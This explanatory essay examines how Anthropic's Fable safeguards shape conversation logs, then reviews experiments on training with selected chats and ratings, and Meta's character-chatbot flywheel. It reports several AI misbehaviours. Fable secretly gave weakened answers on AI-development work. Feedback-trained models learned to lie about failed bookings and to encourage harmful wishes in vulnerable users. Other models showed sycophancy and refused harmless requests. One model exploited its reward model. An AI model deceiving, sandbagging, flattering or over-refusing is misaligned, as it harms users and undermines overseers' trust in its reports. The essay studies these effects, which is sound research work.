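Anthropic's Fable models often reroute requests that an older chatbot would have refused. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. This felt like a refusal to many people, and The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) described it as one the day after the launch.

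Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. This was a minor nuisance for most users, but the filters rerouted most requests about biology or chemistry. The average is a poor guide to any single subject. If 3 per cent of sessions concerned biology or chemistry, for example, the filters could have rerouted all of them and the overall figure could still have been below 5 per cent.

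Anthropic worried that well-resourced groups might use its models for dangerous biology research, and that the models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models (the family that includes Fable) beat specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. Intent is also hard to judge from a request, because even making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen first.

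Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody. The selection in Fable's early logs was therefore partly intentional, and it leaves a gap in the data even if the wide margin is easy to defend as a safety measure.

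The margin first grew and then shrank. After Amazon researchers reported a weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter filter for its return on 1 July and acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programming is one of Claude's main uses, so even a modest rise in false alarms on coding requests would affect many conversations.

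In August Anthropic relaxed the biology filter, which led to the reduction of about 85 per cent described earlier. It said then that the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks in its testing, but in September it said the figure covered harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is correct, total biology-related fallbacks fell by less than 85 per cent, because the new filter still catches most professional research. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that, while Anthropic was tuning the safeguards, users complained that harmless requests set them off and that sessions stopped mid-task.

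The update kept virology, toxicology and molecular design on the restricted side. Suppose that of 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 900 came from everyday health questions and 100 from professional research. If the new filter lets through 850 of the everyday questions, 150 fallbacks remain, and two-thirds of them come from researchers. The gap is then much smaller but more concentrated in one occupation.

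Anthropic made a similar change in cybersecurity in September with Fable 5.1. It began to let the model look for software vulnerabilities and told Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session. It continued to reroute requests for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and requests to write code that exploits a flaw. The filters still affected programming more widely. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step coding tasks.

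Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If a toxicologist and a penetration tester both use Fable, the log may therefore contain answers from two different older models.

The record of a block also depends on settings. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, says that the app labels each rerouted answer with the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Companies that use the model through the API get no rerouted answer unless they have set up rerouting. The same blocked question can therefore leave an answer from Opus, a pause, or a note of why the model stopped, so counting only rerouted answers would miss some blocks.

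### Hidden limits on AI research

At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model's 319-page safety document disclosed this restriction. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

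AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the non-profit research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was widening its lead by using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that the limits could hurt people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had defended the policy as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, but then apologised and made the restriction visible. By September the restriction covered what the company called a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training and AI chip design.

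The objections concerned honesty and competition, but hidden limits are also bad for data. With a visible fallback, both the developer and the person rating the answer know which model wrote it. If Fable had secretly given a weak answer, a researcher might have pressed thumbs-down because the model seemed incompetent. A reward model trained on that rating would have learned something false about which answers experts prefer from the model when its abilities aren't limited. Anthropic could have marked these conversations internally and removed them, but the public had no way to know whether it did. At 0.03 per cent of traffic, the damage to a general training set would have been slight, and it would have fallen almost entirely on people who build AI systems.

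### Vetted users

Professionals whose work is blocked by the filters can apply for a version with fewer filters. This began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that access was later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program now handle access to the newer models.

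When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences scheme in partnership with the US government, and only American organisations had access to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company had recently expanded both schemes, and invites organisations to apply. Security teams can also get adjusted safeguards on the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

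Vetting gives some experts access without opening the model to everyone, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Fable is useless for biology. But the people it admits will be an unrepresentative sample of biologists. They are likely to work for established institutions with the staff to complete an application, and in the early months they all worked for American ones. A biologist in Nairobi or a pharmacologist with no employer would have been missing from both the Mythos logs and Fable's biology logs. Such researchers may ask different questions from those at a large drug company, for example because they study local diseases or can't afford the same equipment.

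### Whether Anthropic may train on these conversations

Anthropic has promised business customers not to train Claude on conversations kept under the 30-day rule. At launch it also ruled out using the data for anything unrelated to safety, though it said the data would help it find and reduce false alarms.

Vetted organisations presumably fall under the same promise. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 describes the 30-day retention as being for safety monitoring and does not mention training. Anthropic's commercial terms let it train on a business conversation that somebody rates, but the company has not made clear whether this applies to ratings from vetted scientists. The September announcement also mentioned admitting vetted individuals, whose accounts could have different terms.

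The position for ordinary consumers is even less clear. Anthropic's general terms allow it to train on their chats unless they opt out, and its description of fallbacks does not exempt rerouted conversations. Anthropic says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the filters, but it does not say whether it uses rerouted chats to train Claude itself.

Anthropic has also not disclosed whether a fallback counts as a flag for safety review. It may use flagged conversations even after a user opts out of training. If every fallback counts, a nurse's question about a toxin could be used in safety research even though she has turned training off. If only suspected attacks count, her question would be excluded along with her other chats.

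Any claim about how the fallbacks affect later Claude models is therefore an inference. Whether or not Anthropic trains on rerouted chats, a later model's training data will probably contain few examples of a Fable model working with a professional biologist, because the filters block those conversations for the public and the retention promise probably keeps vetted users' conversations out of training.

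So far this has not stopped Claude from improving at biology. On a test of designing proteins to bind a chosen target, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, according to Anthropic. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the score rose from 78.3 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic must be getting the relevant skills from a source other than the public's blocked conversations. However, the two models came out only about two months apart, and both tests have answers that a laboratory or a computer can check. They don't measure whether Claude understands a vague question from a toxicologist or notices which detail she has left out. If the missing conversations do any harm, it is more likely to appear in those skills.

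## What training experiments show about selected conversations and ratings

Researchers can isolate the effect of a gap in the training data by training copies of the same model and varying only the data. These experiments cover the step from recorded conversations and ratings to the finished model. Most use small models, and in several another AI system plays the user.

### More data from one group of users

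In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command family on about 166,000 examples each. Chatbot Arena supplied none of the examples for the first copy, 30 per cent for the second and 70 per cent for the third. The rest came from a private collection covering instructions, languages, maths and code.

The researchers then gave each copy 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the time, the copy with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came with the first 30 per cent of Arena data. If the same pattern holds for other groups of users, a company with no data from a group could gain a lot by adding a fairly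 small share of that group's conversations to its training data.

The gain did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, where the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that the benefit of Arena data is highly specific. They may be right, but MMLU is a weak test of that claim. Few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and each mixture was trained only once, so the small dip could be due to chance. Prompts from another group, such as office workers, would have been a better test.

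Some of the improvement could also come from repeated questions. Of the Arena prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. The site's visitors also have unusual interests. One release of 33,000 prompts contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of languages changes quickly too. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025, a change that an English-only test can't measure.

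*Arena Learning* (2024) reports a broader benefit from a simulated version of the Arena. Over several rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter WizardLM model raised its average on a set of general benchmarks from 57.75 to 68.08. Its developers concentrated on prompts that were hard for the model, and used 33,700 of 90,000 examples. This is compatible with the Cohere result, because the WizardLM comparison is between a model and a later version with more training, while the Cohere copies all had the same amount. Selecting data can still help when the developer selects for difficulty. A filter that reroutes a toxicologist's questions probably selects against difficulty, since it removes some of the hardest requests from the log.

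### Training a model to win users' approval

Ratings give a developer more control over a model's behaviour than prompts do, but they can also do more damage. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another copy of Llama 3 8B played most of these users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the rated conversations and then used the updated model in the next round.

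The researchers designed the simulated users to sometimes approve of harmful behaviour. In one setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence liked a chatbot that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a broken tool, and users disliked hearing about the error. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging the drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to play down the risks when someone was unsure about doing something harmful.

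At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share who did so to 2 per cent in the therapy setting. The model learned to pick out those users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the rest sensible advice.

A small example shows why the majority's ratings do not protect these users. Suppose the 2 per cent like only the harmful answer and everyone else likes only the sensible one. A chatbot that treats everybody alike can please at most 98 per cent of people, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please all of them. Telling them apart adds only two percentage points of approval, but it does not lower the majority's ratings.

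The model identified vulnerable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The behaviour persisted when the notes did not describe them as gullible. Removing names and account numbers from training data would therefore not prevent the behaviour if people reveal the same traits while chatting.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same on them as it had before training. Mixing in safety examples, up to three-quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice but improved the benchmark scores.

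Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies it detected but left the discouraging remarks, which still earned approval. A company that screens its rated chats for bad behaviour could likewise train its model on the bad behaviour the screen misses.

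We don't know how many real users reward harmful answers this consistently. The experiment shows only that a small minority doing so is enough. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from human raters taught models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. Those raters were judging answers for researchers, so the model had no information about them individually and could not have singled out the gullible ones.

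### How strongly people prefer agreement

Researchers decide what simulated users prefer, so the size of the problem in practice depends on what real people reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers chose between two answers from Anthropic's early models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

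The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness.

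Agreement is often the right response, however, so a count of agreeing answers mixes flattery with accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test cases. The researchers applied it to three public datasets.

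| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Gap when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

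The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining cases. Without those cases, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. This preference was mild, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. Cheng and colleagues (2026, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues) likewise found that preferred answers in four datasets were only slightly more flattering than rejected ones.

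The last column is more worrying for a company that trains on its own users' ratings. When someone was wrong about a moral or personal question, Arena visitors strongly favoured agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred pushback. That column may rest on little more than 100 cases, because the researchers reported any category above that number. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the gap. Still, someone pressing a thumbs button in ChatGPT is more like an Arena visitor than an annotator with instructions, because she is judging an answer to her own question.

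### When training amplifies agreement

A mild preference in the ratings can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning that they analyse,

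new odds of agreeing = old odds × A / C

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. A is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and C is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement on that prompt increases exactly when A is larger than C. When β is small, this condition simplifies to the agreeing answers having a higher average score than the correcting ones.

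Stronger training can reverse the direction. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent, which are unusually charming, score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25, so gentle training favours correction. But at β = 1, A is about 8.4 and C is about 2.7, so the odds of agreeing triple, the opposite of what a developer would expect from the average scores alone.

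The scores come from ratings, and a reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer across these pairs. If the usual reward-model formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even if raters lean towards agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters pick the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs and 5 per cent of the time in a tenth, their strong preference for correction in the tenth pair brings the average down to about −0.11.

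This condition shows how an access policy could change a model's honesty. In a hypothetical example, experts pick the agreeing answer 10 per cent of the time, because they know the belief is false, and everyone else picks it 60 per cent of the time. If experts supply 30 per cent of the ratings, the agreeing answer wins 45 per cent of comparisons and scores 0.2 lower than the correction. If half-empty conversations and refusals drive experts away until they supply only 10 per cent of the ratings, the agreeing answer wins 55 per cent and scores 0.2 higher.

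In an example with invented numbers, a model agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time before training. Training with β = 5 lowers this rate to 14 per cent if the original raters rate the answers, but raises it to 54 per cent if most of the experts have left. The starting model and the questions are the same in both cases, and only the raters differ.

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on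 the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. This matched the direction the theory predicts, but a different outcome would have been surprising because the researchers used the same kind of reward score to sort the prompts and to choose the answers.

Results from full training are more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers, two of the kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, which no company has.

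Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may believe the mistakes their prompts contain. They did not test this. If they are right, training on independent raters' judgments would produce less flattering models than training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even if both groups judged answers to other people's questions equally well.

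Another remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing, which in the example above is 0.2. This remedy requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement. A model trained with the penalty may also learn to express agreement indirectly, in ways the detector misses.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with AI judges that each followed written criteria for one value, such as supportiveness. The value names came from a study of about 308,000 real conversations with an AI model. Claude wrote the criteria without being asked about flattery, but its criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". For each of 20 values, the researchers compared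 a model whose judge favoured the value with one whose judge favoured its opposite.

All 20 models trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts. The average gap was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect, whereas 20 values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions. The danger therefore comes from particular criteria, and a developer can read and correct those more easily than the habits of a million users.

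### Refusals in the training data

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests can also start refusing harmless ones. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They used the HH-RLHF dataset, which has two parts. One is about helpfulness. In the other, about a quarter of the data, workers tried to provoke a model and then chose the less harmful of two answers. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the helpfulness part only, another on the whole dataset, and a third on the dataset without any prompts that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested how often each copy refused dangerous requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

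| Model | Training data | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Everything | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Everything | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
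| | Everything | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data taught all three models to refuse dangerous requests, but also made them refuse between a sixth and a third of the harmless ones. Some of these responses probably weren't refusals, because the researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model doesn't understand the question.

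The confusion came from the data. Chehbouni and colleagues read a sample of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful and found that only 12 per cent declined properly or explained the danger. Another 44 per cent were useless, for instance because the model repeated the question, and the remaining 44 per cent were harmful but better than the alternative. Workers could choose only between answers that the old model had produced. The same limit applies to ratings of a deployed chatbot. If neither the refusal nor the fallback answer is good, the log contains no good answer to prefer.

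Refusal rates also varied by the group mentioned. After training on all the data, GPT-2 refused 92 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30 per cent that mentioned young people and 20 per cent that mentioned older people. Words for age were more common in the helpful part of the data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the part where workers tried to provoke the model. A model can thus learn to treat a word as a sign of danger because the word appeared mostly in dangerous contexts during training. The same could happen with "venom" if a company trained on flagged toxicology questions but had few ordinary ones.

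Removing every prompt with an identity term from the training data reduced false refusals in two of the three models and barely changed them in the third. It also made all three refuse fewer harmful requests. Even without these prompts, the models refused 17 to 23 per cent of harmless requests, so when a topic was missing from the data, they applied what they had learned about refusing from other prompts.

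### Public chat logs and the wording of requests

Training data can cover a topic and still have gaps because of how people phrase their requests. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed the English prompts used in the post-training of three open models, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tülu 3. Depending on the model and the stage of training, 59 to 87 per cent of prompts ended with a command, and most of the rest ended with a question.

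The imbalance affects refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. All 16 models tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, were more likely to answer a harmful request when it was phrased in at least one other grammatical form than when it was a command. Gemma 2 2B refused between 8 and 30 per cent of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, depending only on their grammar.

To check whether the data caused this, Klerings and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of the examples Tülu 3 was trained to imitate. The first copy's safety examples were all phrased as commands, while the second's took varied grammatical forms. For requests in the form the first copy handled worst, it gave a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts to 85 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the second copy. The two copies had nearly the same general ability, but the success rate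 of harmful requests phrased as plain commands rose from 0 in the first to 23 per cent in the second, probably because the second had fewer safety examples in that form.

Companies that take their safety examples from flagged requests could create a similar gap. Requests worded in ways that the filters missed will be in the log as ordinary conversations, and a company that doesn't look for them may train its next model to answer them.

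Klerings and colleagues did not sort the prompts by origin, so the surplus of commands could come from real users, hired writers or AI-generated text, each of which would need a different remedy. Researchers do reuse public logs. The Cohere experiment trained on Arena battles, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues took their training prompts from the Arena and HH-RLHF. Through this reuse, the unusual interests of one website's visitors can influence models those visitors have never used.

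### Learning every night from users' reactions

Most of these experiments train a model once or for a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models that retrained every night, some for a simulated year. Each day a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks in a simulated online store. At night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp repeated this with different judges and scored the model on 50 tasks it never practised.

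When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, it reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by day 14. Models that judged themselves with the user's comments in view did no better. Over a year, five of them peaked at an average of 52 and ended at 5. The successful models mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the scores are weak evidence about subtler skills.

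Kongsilp then built a separate small model to read users' reactions. Much of its training material came from two datasets derived from WildChat, so the habits of people who wanted free access to ChatGPT partly determined what the model counted as satisfaction. An early version treated politeness as approval, so it counted attempts as successes when simulated shoppers thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. Three of five shopping models learned from such failures on the first night and never recovered.

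A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of the attempts they trained on had failed. They trained on only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for the models judged by true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of data caused the decline. A company that trains only on clearly rated chats must also choose between cleaner data and more data, though with millions of users it is much less likely to run short.

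Across 97 runs, models with more failures among their lessons did worse on day 14, with a rank correlation of −0.81. This correlation overstates the effect, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since every model started at about the same level. Of 20 models that relied on the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

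Even when the model read users' reactions correctly, those reactions were unreliable if users couldn't see the result. In a second test, the model worked as a customer-service agent, changing bookings and orders in a database that customers couldn't access. Customers sincerely thanked it after it had failed. As a result, 80 per cent of the examples it learned from were failures, and the share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent in a month.

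Another copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained only on attempts that had truly succeeded, and it also got worse at some tasks. About three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks, although the training set had more than twice as many retail tasks, because the model was better at airline tasks to begin with. Its airline score rose from 28 to 35 per cent, but its retail score fell from 11 to 6, and its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32 to 10. The tests were small, with only three runs per condition, so the airline and retail changes could be noise, but the fall in telecom is large. The model produced most data where it was already good and got worse elsewhere, which is the nearest thing in these experiments to the narrowing that a data flywheel might cause.

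### Larger models and real users

Some of these effects appear in bigger models too. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the grammar study, the weakness got worse with size in three of eight model families. Leading systems are larger still, and their developers combine ratings with expert examples, automatic tests and repeated checks before release. Developers would probably notice a sudden collapse like those in the shopping experiment, but they could much more easily miss flattery aimed at 2 per cent of users, because most checks report averages.

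The size of an effect carries over less well than its direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, most of them commercial, questions that invited inappropriate agreement. Without information about the user, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent. Adding a one-paragraph user profile increased the rate for every model, by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira's formula helps explain why training on ratings might also do less harm to a well-trained model. If a model agrees with false beliefs 1 per cent of the time, the training that raised the rate from 30 to 54 per cent in the earlier example would raise it to only 2.7 per cent.

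Simulated users are the weaker part of the evidence. They reward what the researcher decided they should, and real people may be ruder, vaguer or less consistent. A bigger model may also read users' reactions better, though the 32-billion-parameter model that helped to train Kongsilp's reader mistook half of the politely unhappy reactions for approval, including ones it had written itself. But a bigger model would not help with the customer-service failures, because a customer who can't see the database can't know that her refund failed, and will thank the model whatever its size.

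## What companies measured when they trained on their own users

A company that trains a model on its users' conversations can test the new model on real people at full scale, which most laboratory experiments can't do. Meta and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, have published unusually detailed accounts of doing this. Their accounts cover the recorded conversations, the training, and how the next users reacted. They don't show how access or usage policies affect the recorded conversations, because neither company compared models trained under different policies.

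### Meta's character chatbots

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Meta opened the product to the public in July 2024, after seven versions, and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. Meta prioritized getting people to chat more over accuracy.

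Each round began with the previous version's traffic. Software removed conversations that failed safety or privacy checks, then thinned out prompts that closely resembled one another. Meta then capped each character, however popular, at 3 per cent of the conversations and required at least 10 per cent to be opening exchanges. It also balanced the sample by language, region, conversation length and what the user wanted, sometimes to match real traffic and sometimes to meet its own targets.

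A character that attracted a fifth of all chats would therefore make up only 3 per cent of the sample, leaving more room for obscure ones. This is a sensible way to stop one popular character from dominating the next model. But reweighting can't restore the conversations that the filters removed or the exchanges that the live product blocked as unsafe.

Trained annotators then judged the sampled conversations and held some of their own with the characters. They ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, marked needless refusals and rewrote poor answers. Meta trained its main reward model on these rankings. It also trained smaller models to predict what users would do, but used only two of the predictions: whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes and whether they would press thumbs-up. These only helped choose examples for the new model to imitate. So although many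 of the prompts came from users, most of the judgement about what made a good answer came from annotators.

Meta trained the new model first on selected answers and then with reinforcement learning. It mixed in Llama 3.1's original post-training data to preserve general skills, so part of the training data did not depend on the characters' traffic. It then randomly assigned some users to the new version and others to the current one for seven days, typically with 10 per cent of traffic in each group.

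### Results of the week-long tests

Meta measured "breadth", the average share of days in the test period on which people used the product, and "depth", the average amount of activity among those who used it at all. The table's last two columns give the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the new version's answer to the old one's.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model's preference, user prompts | Reward model's preference, internal prompts |
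|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

*The 95 per cent interval includes zero.

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both measures. Their detailed figures are a little weaker, since version 8's estimate for breadth is slightly negative and only four versions clearly raised both. Still, the gains are large for a mature product, and because users were randomly assigned, differences between them are unlikely to explain the gains.

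Depth leaves out anyone who did nothing, so it can rise just because the least keen users leave. Breadth would fall if that happened, but it rose clearly in the versions with the biggest gains in depth, so users leaving probably isn't the main explanation for those gains.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from training on users' conversations, because two versions also added picture features. Version 9 introduced pictures on request. In a test against text alone, that feature raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, as much as the version's whole gain. Version 10 let characters send pictures unprompted, which Meta calls the main cause of that version's improvement.

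One experiment isolates the users' contribution better. Meta trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on those from earlier versions. Using the latest prompts instead of the earlier ones raised depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent. Nie and colleagues attribute the gains to the match between the prompts and the model's current behaviour, although users' interests may also have changed. They give no uncertainty range for either figure. For comparison, changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5 per cent.

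Needless refusals on user traffic also fell, but the published figures disagree about how far. The main text reports a drop from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the appendix gives 48.8 per cent for version 9, 14.9 per cent for version 14 and 20.4 per cent for version 15. Both sets of figures show a big improvement, but only those in the main text suggest that the problem had nearly disappeared. The measure also counts only refusals by the model itself, so it probably misses harmless prompts that a separate safety filter blocked.

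The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. Most of that increase can't be due to the public, because the share had already risen from 47.3 to 55.6 per cent before the launch. It reached 63 per cent in version 8, three weeks after the launch, and the appendix has no later figures.

Training for engagement might also damage other skills. Meta's main comparison uses version 7, from just before the launch, which scored below Llama 3 70B on every benchmark listed. On MBPP, a test of short programs, it scored 66.6 per cent against Llama's 86. The appendix gives later scores. By version 14, MMLU had risen from 79.5 to 84.5 per cent, slightly above the original Llama, and MATH from 50.5 to 58.7, still well below Llama's 68, but MBPP had fallen to 55.8. The programming loss is a reason for concern, but scores on HumanEval, another programming test, barely changed,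 and Meta did not test whether character chats caused either result.

### Version 12 and outdated reward models

When people used version 12, depth fell by 2.9 per cent, even though the reward model had scored its answers above the old version's on 70.7 per cent of user prompts, the highest figure of any version. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the old version higher. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited peculiarities of the reward model on user traffic without making the characters more engaging. This is overfitting, in which a model fits its training material too closely and does worse elsewhere.

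Meta responded with a rule that the reward model's preference for a new version should stay below 65 per cent, and ideally around 60. Its results only modestly support that limit, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user prompts and did very well with users. The gap between the two kinds of prompt looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But there was only one clear failure, so any threshold is a guess.

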